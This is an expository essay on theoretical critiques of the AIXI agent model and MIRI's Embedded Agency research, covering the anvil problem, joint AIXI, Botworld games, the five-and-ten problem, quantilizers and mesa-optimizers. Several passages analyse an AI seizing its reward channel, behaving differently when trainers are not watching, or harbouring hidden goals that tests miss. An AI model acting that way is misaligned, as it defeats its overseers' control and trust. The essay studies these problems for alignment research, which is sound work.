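Bensinger made three charges against AIXI, which he called immortalism (it ignores its own destruction), preference solipsism (it cares only about its rewards) and non-self-improvement. They are predictions about what a physical AIXI would do, and in 2014 nobody had proved them. Each depends on a different part of Hutter's formula, so one can be right and another wrong.

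### What each charge rests on

Immortalism is the anvil problem. Bensinger imagined researchers who find a computer powerful enough to run AIXI and reward AIXI for doing science. It does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. The charge rests on the condition under the last sum, $U(q, a_1..a_m) = o_1r_1..o_mr_m$. Only programs that return a percept in every cycle up to $m$ can meet it, so a program whose output stops in cycle 50 because the anvil has landed is left out of the calculation. The row of maxima also includes an action for every cycle up to $m$, even those after the anvil lands. AIXI therefore considers which percepts it might receive after its hardware is smashed, but never the possibility of receiving none.

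Preference solipsism comes from the bracketed sum of rewards, $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$. A program $q$ may simulate a whole planet, but AIXI counts only the rewards it returns. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per cycle, while seizing the reward circuit takes one cycle without reward and then yields 1 per cycle. With ten cycles left, work is worth 6 and seizing the circuit is worth 9, so AIXI seizes it. This doesn't require AIXI to be part of the world. Someone playing a video game only for points would use a cheat code for the same reason, despite being outside the game.

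AIXI has no reason to improve how it chooses actions, because the maxima in its formula already assume the best available action in every future cycle. A better way of choosing would add nothing to the total reward it expects. AIXI can value a stronger arm or a sharper camera, because these change what the environment returns, but it has no reason to value a faster processor for its own thinking unless somebody rewards it for installing one. The ideal AIXI is right about this, since its thinking is already unlimited, but a physical approximation would be wrong to see no value in a faster processor.

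### Would AIXI drop the anvil?

Bensinger tested the first charge in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a mock dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Three AIXI researchers commented on drafts of his posts, and he published their comments anonymously. One thought death was not a special case. For planning purposes, the researcher argued, an agent that receives no more observations is in the same position as one that sees "black" and gets the worst possible reward in every cycle, and AIXI has plenty of programs that predict that outcome. The researcher said AIXI might still drop the anvil before learning that this is bad, but so might any learner, including a human.

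Newer definitions of AIXI also allow percepts to run out. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add up the agent's rewards cycle by cycle, so a program whose output stops contributes only the rewards it returned before stopping. They mention that the missing output can be interpreted as the agent's death, but they regard it mainly as a technical device.

Under this definition, immortalism is a matter of probability. Suppose AIXI has ten cycles left and can earn 0.5 per cycle if it leaves the anvil alone. It suspects that smashing its metal case would earn 1 per cycle, but assigns probability $p$ to its percepts stopping instead. Dropping the anvil is worth $10(1-p)$ and leaving it alone is worth 5, so AIXI leaves it alone if $p$ is above one half. The question is whether AIXI can come to assign such a high $p$ before it drops the anvil.

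Bensinger thought AIXI could not learn to predict that a falling anvil would end its experience. Suppose a program has predicted every percept so far and contains an instruction to stop when the anvil lands. Without that instruction, the program is shorter and has predicted the past equally well. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the shorter program has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight, and nothing that happens before the anvil lands can change this ratio. Xia objected that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, Solomonoff's method may well predict 2 and then endless zeros. Bensinger replied that a robot's experiences do not approach their end in such a regular pattern. He said that for AIXI, predicting an end to all experience is like predicting the word "pineapple" after a run of numbers.

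The argument from length assumes that stopping takes an extra instruction, which may be wrong. A program that simulates physics and prints the contents of one register may have nothing to print once the simulated anvil destroys the register, and it might need extra instructions to continue. One commenter argued that a program which predicts experiences after the smash has to make an exception for one piece of the universe, and so is longer. Another replied that every useful program already singles out that piece, because AIXI's percepts come from there. This is true, but an instruction to read a register does not determine what the program does once the register is gone. That depends on how the program represents the register, and neither side had a proof.

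One of the anonymous researchers estimated that AIXI initially assigns a probability of about $2^{-K(t)}$ to dying in cycle $t$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $t$. This probability is tiny for most cycles. The researcher thought that suitable experience could bring it arbitrarily close to 1, and said this conjecture was worth proving or disproving.

According to a commenter who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter, he thought it would not matter in practice. Just as a person writing on paper can see both the words and the hand that writes them, an AIXI with a camera would watch itself act and build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. That exception weakens the argument, because the anvil would destroy that part.

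Another commenter suggested a case that avoids this problem. Suppose a single AIXI runs on several machines in different cities, which share their data. Whenever somebody destroys one of the machines, the view from that city goes black and the robot arms there stop moving. AIXI could learn this pattern and infer by ordinary induction, without any concept of death, that losing every machine would leave it with no view and no arms anywhere. A sceptic replied that AIXI would still not regard any of the machines as itself, but admitted having no proof that it would behave irrationally.

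Xia also argues that humans could train AIXI to avoid danger. A trainer could take away a little reward whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil, and Solomonoff induction generalises so well that AIXI should recognise a ninth danger after learning about eight. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what its trainers punish, which won't include deadly things they overlook. It might also notice that punishment comes only when someone's hand is near the button, and explore the cliff edge when nobody is there.

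Small punishments may not deter AIXI. Suppose it expects a punishment of 1 for going over a cliff. It also assigns a 1 per cent probability to finding a reward of 500 at the bottom, and otherwise expects its rewards to continue as before. Its expected reward is then 0.01 × 500 − 1 = 4 higher if it jumps than if it stays put. To deter it reliably, the trainers would have to deceive an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment about as large as all the reward it could otherwise receive.

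A better reason for doubt is that, as Leike and Hutter note, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of the actions it doesn't take. If it has never dropped an anvil on itself, its beliefs about doing so are therefore not guaranteed to be accurate. They may depend indefinitely on its prior, and so on the choice of the universal machine $U$.

Leike and Hutter show how much this choice can matter. For any computable policy, they construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI almost certain that any departure from the policy will bring zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays far enough above zero. The policy could be to work hard and keep away from anvils, or to work hard until cycle 100 and then drop one, so Hutter's theory alone does not determine whether AIXI drops the anvil. A dogmatic AIXI could play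 a video game just as badly, so the problem does not come from embeddedness.

The same paper weakens Hutter's result that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true of every policy when the environments are all the computable ones, and this includes a policy of dropping anvils at the first opportunity.

### Interference with the agent's actions

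Damage need not make AIXI fail. One of the anonymous researchers imagined that from cycle 718 onwards, something in the world swaps two of AIXI's actions. When AIXI chooses to stretch out its left arm, it sees the right arm move and learns that its actions now work differently. Any computable interference with its actions or sensors is just another environment for it to learn. The researcher added that the chip running AIXI would need no upgrades, since it could already compute the uncomputable, and that AIXI could learn to upgrade the rest of its robot body.

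This reply assumes that AIXI remembers what it chose rather than what its hardware sent out. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, found that a similar difference lay behind his long disagreement with Hutter. Hutter had always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, since people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along fine. The two men had different definitions of what AIXI does when its history contains actions it would not have chosen.

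On the usual definition, AIXI accepts the recorded actions as they are. Suppose an electrode makes it output "left" when its formula had selected "right". AIXI then continues from a history that contains "left", but it doesn't treat that action as evidence that the environment can interfere with its choices, so it does not learn what the electrode did.

Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions. In every cycle, the agent uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen from the beginning. It works out that it would have chosen "right", sees the left arm move, and can learn that electrodes change the effects of its choices. Let $\pi$ be ordinary AIXI, $\pi'$ the modified version, $\mu$ the environment and $f$ a computable form of interference. Wyeth proved that

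$$V_{\mu}^{\,f \circ \pi'} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi}$$

The left side is the value the modified agent gets when $f$ alters its actions. The right side is the value an undisturbed AIXI gets in $\mu_f$, an environment with the interference built in. The modified agent therefore does as well as AIXI would in that environment.

The argument from this theorem to the anvil is informal. Engineers would first tamper harmlessly with the agent's hardware while it watched the effects. The agent would learn the physics of tampering and could infer that an anvil would interfere with its actions permanently. It would then avoid the anvil without believing that its choices depend on its hardware. Wyeth also considered whether an approximation of this agent might seek more computing power. It might come to see its past mistakes as interference and conclude that a better computer would reduce them, but he could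 not prove this.

### Games that an embodied AIXI-tl loses

Soares looked for a failure that no amount of learning could repair. The game mentioned earlier, which a physical AIXI-tl loses, was one of two he described in 2014. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid of cells where robots carry computers that are also part of the simulation. One robot, Rob, has cargo worth 1 dollar, and another, Omega, has cargo worth 100. Omega inspects eight registers of Rob's computer and will trade only if it finds a simple program there that will drop Rob's cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

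The game lasts five steps and then restarts, so that Rob can learn from experience. A small program written for the purpose gets the full reward. An AIXI-tl running on Rob's computer never gets it, however large it is and however long it trains, because it can write only to the output register and so cannot put the required program in the registers that Omega inspects.

In the other game, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but exploiting it takes a long calculation. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if Rob heats up. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if Omega defects. AIXI-tl goes through a vast number of programs before every move and can't pause the search, so it always heats up, Omega defects, and AIXI-tl gets 1.

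Soares used these games to challenge Hutter's claim that AIXI-tl is superior to any other algorithm with the same limits on time and length. A commenter pointed out that Hutter's result covers only algorithms that come with a proof of good performance, so the claim was already too broad. The games show that even a good result of this kind may not hold when the program is inside the world, because the machine's heat and source code affect what happens without passing through its output channel.

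But the games do not show that AIXI-tl has false beliefs. An agent that understood itself and Omega perfectly would also lose the Botworld game if it could write only to the output register. Some commenters therefore blamed the wiring and suggested connecting AIXI-tl's output to its own program. Soares replied that the machine would then be AIXI-tl only for the first step, and the theorems about AIXI-tl would not apply after that. It might replace itself with something useless. Another commenter proposed letting each program that AIXI-tl writes run for a while, then restoring AIXI-tl from a backup. Soares agreed that some variant might win and said he would be interested in studying one.

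### Actions as evidence

The most direct way to put AIXI into the world is to have it predict its own actions by the same method as everything else. Its actions then become evidence about the world, as they are in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues worked out how an agent of this kind could plan over many cycles. They assume a hidden state $s$ that may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. If $h_i$ is the history before cycle $i$, the agent's model of the world is

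$$\mu(s, a_1e_1 \ldots a_te_t) = \mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{t} \mu(a_i \mid s, h_i)\,\mu(e_i \mid s, h_i a_i)$$

The factor $\mu(a_i \mid s, h_i)$ is the agent's prediction of its own action. AIXI's formula has no such factor. Everitt and colleagues require it to be above zero for every possible action, because otherwise the agent could not work out what would happen if it took that action.

One of their examples is about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Suppose 10 per cent of people have it, and 90 per cent of carriers would pet a kitten, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. Petting the kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite costs 10. Among people who pet the kitten, 17 per cent are carriers, compared with 2 per cent of those who don't. Evidential decision theory uses these percentages, so petting is worth 1 − 1.67 = −0.67 and refraining is worth −0.22, which makes refraining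 the better choice. Causal decision theory uses 10 per cent in both cases, because petting a kitten does not give anyone the parasite. Petting is then worth 0 and refraining −1, so petting is the better choice.

Over several cycles, evidential decision theory splits into two versions, because an agent can update on its next action alone or on its whole plan. Suppose the agent takes a perfectly accurate blood test today and will meet the kitten tomorrow, and that choosing to take the test is not evidence of being a carrier. An agent that updates only on its next action puts the probability of a positive result at 10 per cent, while one that updates on a plan to pet the kitten puts it at 17 per cent. Causal decision theory extends naturally in only one way, because tomorrow's petting cannot cause today's result.

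### Joint AIXI

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version of AIXI that updates on its next action. They observe that researchers had usually assumed without proof that such an agent would fail. In a forum post announcing the paper under the same title, Wyeth (2025) wrote that he had looked for a solid proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and found none.

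Their agent is *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff's universal distribution, $\xi_U$, to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as if one process were producing both. To predict what an action will bring, it conditions on having taken that action:

$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h_t a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h_t a_t e_t)}{\xi_U(h_t a_t)}$$

Joint AIXI plans as ordinary AIXI does, but with different probabilities. It weights each hypothesis by how well it predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, whereas ordinary AIXI considers only how well it predicts percepts.

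For example, suppose joint AIXI gives two hypotheses equal weight. The first assigns action 1 a probability of 0.9 and predicts a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. The second assigns action 1 a probability of 0.1 and predicts no reward whatever the agent does. If the agent takes action 1, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and so does the expected reward. If it takes action 0, both fall to 0.1. Joint AIXI therefore takes action 1, although neither hypothesis gives the action any influence on the reward. Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either action.

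Wyeth and Hutter test the predictor in a simple environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit back as a reward. If the program for this copying rule is 10 bits long, Solomonoff's bound limits the total surprise of ordinary AIXI's mixture to 10 bits, whatever the actions are.

The joint predictor has no such limit. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the complete series of correct percepts goes to zero. This can happen even if it doesn't expect the wrong digit in every cycle. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which shows that the probability of the correct next digit can fall below some fixed level under 1 infinitely often. If that level were 0.9, ten such cycles would bring the total probability down to at most 0.35, and a hundred would bring it below 0.00003.

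It follows that the joint predictor does not *dominate* AIXI's. One predictor dominates another if, for some constant $c > 0$, it always gives the data at least $c$ times the probability that the other does. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's predictor does not dominate the joint one either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes help.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove a positive result. Some of Solomonoff's programs stop printing, so his probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. With this change, the probability that the joint predictor gives to the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts never run out. The theorem gives no rate for this convergence. They doubt that the theorem extends to environments that involve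 chance, but that is an open problem.

Together, the two results imply that the original predictor's mistake in the copying environment is to keep assigning probability to hypotheses on which nothing more arrives. Rescaling does not change the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong digits, so the wrong digit's share must have been vanishing already, and the missing probability belongs to those hypotheses. If a lack of output represents death, the predictor keeps assigning probability to the agent's imminent death, which is almost the opposite of immortalism.

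The main limit on the negative result is that it assumes worst-case actions. Joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its own hypotheses, and Wyeth and Hutter could not find useful guarantees about them, so they treated the actions as though an opponent were choosing them. The action sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and joint AIXI may never produce one. In the copying environment, the best policy is to output 1 forever, which is a computable sequence that Solomonoff's method learns to predict. Joint AIXI would therefore avoid the failure if it settled on this policy, but nobody has proved that it would.

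A small change also removes the failure in the copying environment. Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that credits hypotheses for predicting percepts but not for predicting actions. This mixture does dominate AIXI's predictor. MIRI's researchers had developed reflective AIXI, a more radical change, because they presumed that joint AIXI would fail.

These theorems are about learning in a world where the agent also predicts its own actions. They don't include environments that can change the agent's policy or destroy its hardware, so they provide no direct evidence about the anvil problem.

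### How the charges stand

Immortalism is a plausible risk, but the claim that every AIXI would suffer from it is unsupported. The simplest formula leaves out death, but other definitions include the possibility. Some priors would make AIXI destroy itself, while others would keep it away from the anvil. Nobody has proved that an AIXI with an ordinary prior and careful training would drop the anvil on itself, and Wyeth's modified agent gives some reason to expect that a version of AIXI could learn not to.

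The central claim of preference solipsism is true by definition, since AIXI maximises only its rewards. A physical AIXI would plausibly seize its reward channel if it could. In 2011 Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent based on AIXI, each with a "delusion box" that let it alter its own inputs. They argued that all but the knowledge-seeking agent would use the box constantly. One of the anonymous researchers accepted the danger, and thought that trainers could control AIXI at first, as adults control children, but that this might become very hard over long periods.

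The claim that Cartesianism causes this behaviour is unsupported. Alex Mennen, another participant in the LessWrong discussions, described a version of AIXI that has preferences about what happens inside the environment's program. This version still uses Solomonoff induction and is still separate from its environment.

AIXI's formula assigns no value to a better rule for choosing actions. Soares's games prove that a physical AIXI-tl can lose reward because it cannot change its own program. The broader claim that no approximation of AIXI could learn to improve its own thinking is plausible but unproved. An approximation could notice that better hardware tends to bring more reward, but Wyeth considers it an open question whether even his modified agent would then seek better hardware.

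## What did "Embedded Agency" change in 2018?

MIRI's researchers had tried to specify what should replace Solomonoff induction for an agent inside its world. On 29 October 2018, two of them, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, began posting *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated slides that treated prediction as only one part of the problem. They argued that even the idea of choosing an action relies on the agent being outside its world, and that nobody knew what choosing means for an agent inside it. They released a paper version in 2019 and revised it in 2020.

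### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant present the problem through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is a formal model of an agent in Alexei's position.

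Emmy is a robot who acts in the real world. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. These four properties depend on one another. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts she can change.

Alexei chooses by the rule $\arg\max_a f(a)$, where $f(a)$ is the score that follows from action $a$. The rule needs a value of $f$ for every action, including the ones he won't take. Emmy has no such function, because her action is a fact about the one world she is in, and only one action ever happens. It is therefore unclear what it means for her to pick the best one. Better predictions would not help, because she lacks an account of what to predict when she considers an action she won't take.

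This differs from the question Bensinger asked in 2014, which was how a physical reasoner should learn. In the 2018 scheme, naturalized induction is one of seven problems in *embedded world-models*, the area that covers how Emmy can represent a world bigger than she is. The other three areas are *decision theory*, which covers how she chooses; *robust delegation*, which covers how she can build or become something more capable that still pursues her goals; and *subsystem alignment*, which covers how she keeps her own parts from working against her.

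### The five-and-ten problem

In the sequence's main example for decision theory, an agent that wants only money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It is hard to write down a reasoner that knows its own code and reliably takes the ten, even though that is obviously the right choice.

Ordinary conditional probability fails first. Suppose the agent has studied its own code and is certain that it will take the 5. Writing $A$ for its action and $U$ for its payoff, it evaluates the alternative by asking how likely a payoff of 10 is if it takes the 10:

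$$P(U=10 \mid A=10) = \frac{P(U=10 \text{ and } A=10)}{P(A=10)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Jeffrey's decision theory, which lets an agent have beliefs about its own acts, leaves undefined the value of an act that the agent is sure it won't perform, because calculating that value would mean dividing by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoided this by requiring the agent to give every possible action a probability above zero.

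An agent that reasons by logical proof doesn't divide by anything, but it can do worse. Let $A$ now be the agent's program and $U$ the program for the universe, each able to refer to the other's code. $U$ simply returns whatever $A$ returns. $A$ spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

$$\bigl(A()=5 \rightarrow U()=x\bigr) \wedge \bigl(A()=10 \rightarrow U()=y\bigr)$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves such a sentence with $x$ greater than $y$, it returns 5, since it has apparently proved that 5 is the better choice. Otherwise it returns 10. The default is the right answer, so the agent can go wrong only by proving something that sounds absurd. Call the following sentence $P$:

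$$\bigl(A()=5 \rightarrow U()=5\bigr) \wedge \bigl(A()=10 \rightarrow U()=0\bigr)$$

It says that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields nothing. The agent can prove it with the help of Löb's theorem, which also lies behind the Löbian obstacle. If a system proves that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it also proves $P$ itself. With $\Box X$ for "$X$ is provable", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

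In the five-and-ten problem the argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof within reach of the agent's search.
2. The agent then finds a proof that ranks 5 above 10, and returns 5.
3. The universe therefore returns 5 as well, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In standard logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of $P$ is also true.
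5. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. This reasoning needs only the code of $A$ and $U$, so the system can carry it out and prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove $P$.

If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5 dollars. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, although every step in it is valid and $P$ is true. The agent can also prove the sensible sentence, with $x = 5$ and $y = 10$, but its program ignores that sentence because $x$ is smaller than $y$. Both sentences are true because the agent never takes the 10, and in logic a false premise implies anything. The agent believes nothing false, so further thought cannot correct its mistake, which is to treat such a sentence as information about what would have happened if it had taken the 10.

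The five-and-ten problem predates "Embedded Agency". *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, an earlier forum post, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs threaten updateless decision theory (UDT). The post describes an agent that is given a proof, checks that it is valid, and does what it recommends. A malicious supplier can make this agent choose badly by giving it a valid proof. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, written up at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, presents a version for agents that act only once they have proved that an action achieves their goal. UDT requires an agent to suppose that its algorithm gives outputs it does not in fact give, and the five-and-ten problem shows that this can lead to bad choices when "suppose" means ordinary logical implication.

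### Attempts at a repair

One possible repair is to make the agent act on the first proof it finds that settles both payoffs. In this universe it would probably take the 10, since the sensible sentence is very easy to prove. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a universe can behave the same way and be much harder to predict. The sensible proof then gets longer, but the spurious one barely does, because it doesn't require working out what the universe would do if the agent took the 10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a later forum discussion, also expects the correct proof to come first in simple cases and a spurious one to become more likely as the universe gets more complicated.

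A better repair changes the order of the search, so that the agent first asks whether any action provably leads to the highest payoff. It soon proves that taking the 10 yields 10, and takes it. This solves the five-and-ten problem, but the same kind of agent fails in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if an inconsistency in the agent's logic leads it to cross. One reader of the sequence suggested a weaker logic, in which a false statement no longer implies everything. That would block the fourth step above, but the reader did not work out what the agent would do instead.

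Several readers thought the trouble came from letting the agent know its own code perfectly, which no physical machine could do. Demski and Garrabrant answer that adding some uncertainty often makes little difference. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason the same way about the case in which it does.

Uncertainty may also give the agent a defined answer that is wrong. Suppose it believes that it would take the 10 only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that the damage would cost it 100 dollars. The probability of taking the 10 is no longer zero, so the agent can divide by it. But the agent expects 10 − 100 = −90 dollars given that it takes the 10, so it takes the 5. It never learns otherwise, because it never takes the 10 with its circuits intact.

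The agent could instead force itself to take each action occasionally at random, a method called *epsilon-exploration*. If it plays often enough and cannot predict when it is about to explore, it will learn that the 10 is worth 10. But it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished, since nobody could have predicted it and it reveals little about the agent's character. An agent that concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and stole regularly, would not get the job, because the interviewer could predict the thefts from its code.

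Emmy can't find the right answer by trying out different agents in her own place. Someone outside the problem can do that until one of the agents takes the 10, and to them the right answer is obvious anyway. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that this person has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, which is "most of the work".

"Embedded Agency" does not predict that an intelligent machine will leave ten dollars on a table, and it disclaims any worry that machines will have trouble with knowledge of their own actions. People easily choose $10 over $5, even when they know what they will do. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may conclude that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this odd conclusion does no harm because she still takes the $10. The formal agent can reach an equally odd conclusion about taking the $10 and act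 on it by taking the $5.

A commenter in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* describes the puzzle as a test for decision algorithms and says that the breakdown is "not at all inevitable". The commenter adds that one usually has to alter an algorithm before the test applies to it. This seems right, and the search that starts with the highest payoff passes the test. The example proves only that one natural definition of "what would happen if I did this" fails for an agent that can prove facts about itself. Other definitions may still work, and the example doesn't show how often a system that learns from data would run into a similar problem.

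### World-models, successors and parts

A card game links the problem of choosing to the problem of representing the world. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars, and Bob does best by stating what he believes. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, $p$ is 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If she is someone who shows low cards, he infers that any card she hides is high, and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, $p$ is always one half and she loses 25 cents each time.

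UDT recommends never showing the card, because it picks a whole policy before the draw. This requires an earlier self that could foresee every situation. AIXI's earlier self could, since its list includes every computable environment from the start. Emmy has to think of new possibilities as she goes, so her earlier self doesn't know enough to decide for her.

An embedded agent has difficulty representing the world both because it is smaller than the world and because its model is part of the world and can change it. Suppose someone has to map the final route of an unfinished road, and the construction crew will look at the map and deliberately build a different route. No map can then be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows.

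Emmy may also know the laws of physics and the exact state of the universe but be unable to calculate what follows from them. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this kind of ignorance. To update on an observation, a reasoner must know how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. If that would take a thousand years to calculate for some hypothesis, she can't use the observation to revise its probability today. Emmy could assign probabilities to the unproved consequences and revise them as proofs come in, but no computable assignment is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. Every assignment she could use is therefore wrong somewhere, and her beliefs may swing back and forth as she learns more true mathematics.

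Demski and Garrabrant are unsure about the older remedies. They mention Bensinger's bridge hypothesis as a possibility, but doubt that it has the right structure and note that it isn't how one imagines babies learn. They also object that Orseau and Ring defined an embedded agent's intelligence through a designer who thinks about the world from outside, whereas Emmy has to work out how to think from inside it.

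The problem of robust delegation arises because Emmy may not be capable enough to achieve her goals as she is. She can build a successor or improve herself, and for an embedded agent the two are not deeply different, because her future self is just another part of the environment. UDT has her earlier, less capable self choose a policy, which is harder than choosing an action after seeing the observation. With two actions and ten possible observations, the later self chooses between two options, while the earlier self must choose among $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies.

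The earlier self also has to specify what it wants, and errors in the specification grow as the successor gets better at optimising. This is a form of *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. A *quantilizer* limits the damage by ranking a set of trusted actions by the measure and choosing at random from the top fraction $f$. If the measure overrates trusted actions by at most $c$ on average, it overrates the quantilizer's choice by at most $c/f$ on average, because in the worst case all the error falls on the top actions. With $c = 0.01$, choosing from the top tenth limits the expected error to 0.1, and choosing from the top hundredth raises the limit to 1.

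Someone still has to supply the trusted set and estimate $c$. The agent's ability to change itself creates another problem, because a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep choosing this cautiously when it rewrites its own code or builds a successor.

The last area, subsystem alignment, concerns conflict inside the agent. People often solve a problem by searching a large space of programs for one that performs well, as in machine learning. The winning program may pursue a goal of its own, and that goal may match the searcher's only in the cases the searcher checked. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning an optimiser produced by another optimiser. Their example from nature is evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced people who want many other things.

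Testing gives surprisingly little protection in the worst case. Suppose someone needs a program that only ever prints 1, a single 0 would be catastrophic, and nobody can understand the code. To be sure of an arbitrary program of length $L$ by watching its output, they would have to run it at least as long as the slowest program of that length that eventually prints a 0. This time grows faster with $L$ than any computable function. Averaging over all programs of length $L$ doesn't help, because their number grows only exponentially, and the longest time divided by that number still outgrows every computable function. Because the argument assumes that nobody can understand the code, it also gives a reason to learn how to understand it.

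### MIRI's older agenda, rearranged

Demski and Garrabrant describe the sequence as largely a refactoring of the problems in the agent foundations agenda Soares and Fallenstein wrote four years earlier. The headings support this, since the subjects of all six papers that accompanied the agenda reappear in the sequence.

| Heading in the 2014 agenda | Area in the 2018 sequence |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Decision theory |
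| Realistic world-models; logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models |
| Vingean reflection (how a reasoner can trust a more capable successor); error tolerance; value specification | Robust delegation |
| No heading of its own | Subsystem alignment |

"Embedded Agency" mainly added subsystem alignment. Yudkowsky had written about the danger of unintended optimisers in 2015, but the agenda had no section for it. The sequence also connected the topics differently. The agenda listed things that would be valuable to understand about aligning AI systems, while the sequence treats the old topics as approaches to one mystery, how an agent inside the world can work at all.

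*Embedded Agency* changed how the research was presented more than why it was done. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the closing post, says that the series discusses its subject as an intellectual puzzle rather than an instrumental strategy. The post adds that curiosity is not the ultimate reason for the work. Most researchers in the area do it because of the risks from AI, and they expect the dualistic picture to get less accurate as AI systems get smarter.

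Presenting the puzzles as a strategy had led readers to ask how each one could directly cause a particular disaster. The post says that in most cases there is no such direct connection. MIRI was concerned that today's basic concepts of agency do not transfer to an agent inside the world, and that developers who still relied on them while building powerful systems would be in a bad position. Nobody at MIRI imagined that future systems would fail by being "too Bayesian", or that anyone would write them in second-order logic.

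This claim is more modest than a prediction of failure, and harder to test. The five-and-ten problem is good evidence that the concepts don't transfer, but much weaker evidence that builders need better ones. The post mentions that evolution produced human brains by brute force, without any understanding of these problems. MIRI answers that people should want confidence in what they have built, which evolution did not have. The series deliberately leaves out the longer arguments that make the full case for this.

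### How readers received it

The series appeared as the Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion, officially opened, and was one of three sequences that the site published in daily instalments. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, strongly recommended the opening post as a great summary, but he was pessimistic about finding a "correct" account of what would happen under other choices. People disagree about what would happen if a country legalised drugs, for instance, partly because some assume that public opinion has changed first and others don't. He suspected that people get by with causal models of some parts of the world, and that a machine might do the same without solving Newcomb's problem.

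He was more troubled by agents whose hypotheses do not include the truth. In machine learning, a wrong set of hypotheses can lead to very bad results, and he did not see how to deal with this even approximately. A week later he added that he was less confident than MIRI seemed to be that intelligence has a clean general formulation, because intelligence might depend a lot on the environment.

Members of LessWrong liked the series very much. Its opening post, *Embedded Agents*, came first out of 75 in the forum's *2018 Review*, a vote held about a year later on the best posts of 2018. Only 59 of the 430 eligible members voted, and most posts received 10 to 20 votes, but the organisers thought it very unlikely that the top posts could have ended up much lower. In reviews of the post, one reader said the series was the first thing that had made MIRI's research understandable, and another said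 it was the first writing on AI alignment that seemed to ask the right questions. This reception is good evidence that the series explained MIRI's problems well, but weak evidence that they are the right problems, since the voters belonged to the forum where MIRI's ideas had developed.

In *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks, a prospective donor, described MIRI's method as finding where current models of agents fail and trying to improve those models. Larks found the work abstract and "hard to independently judge", because it rarely had an immediate application and required considerable belief in MIRI's long-term vision.

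People still use the four properties as a checklist. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems*, a recent LessWrong post by a self-described newcomer, applies them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Within a single conversation, such a model looks dualistic because its inputs and outputs are clear and it has already finished learning. The separation weakens over longer periods, because developers train new models partly on people's conversations with old ones, and what a model tells its users can change the world that later models learn from. The post reports no experiment, but it gives a concrete case in which the boundary between agent and world depends on the length of time considered.

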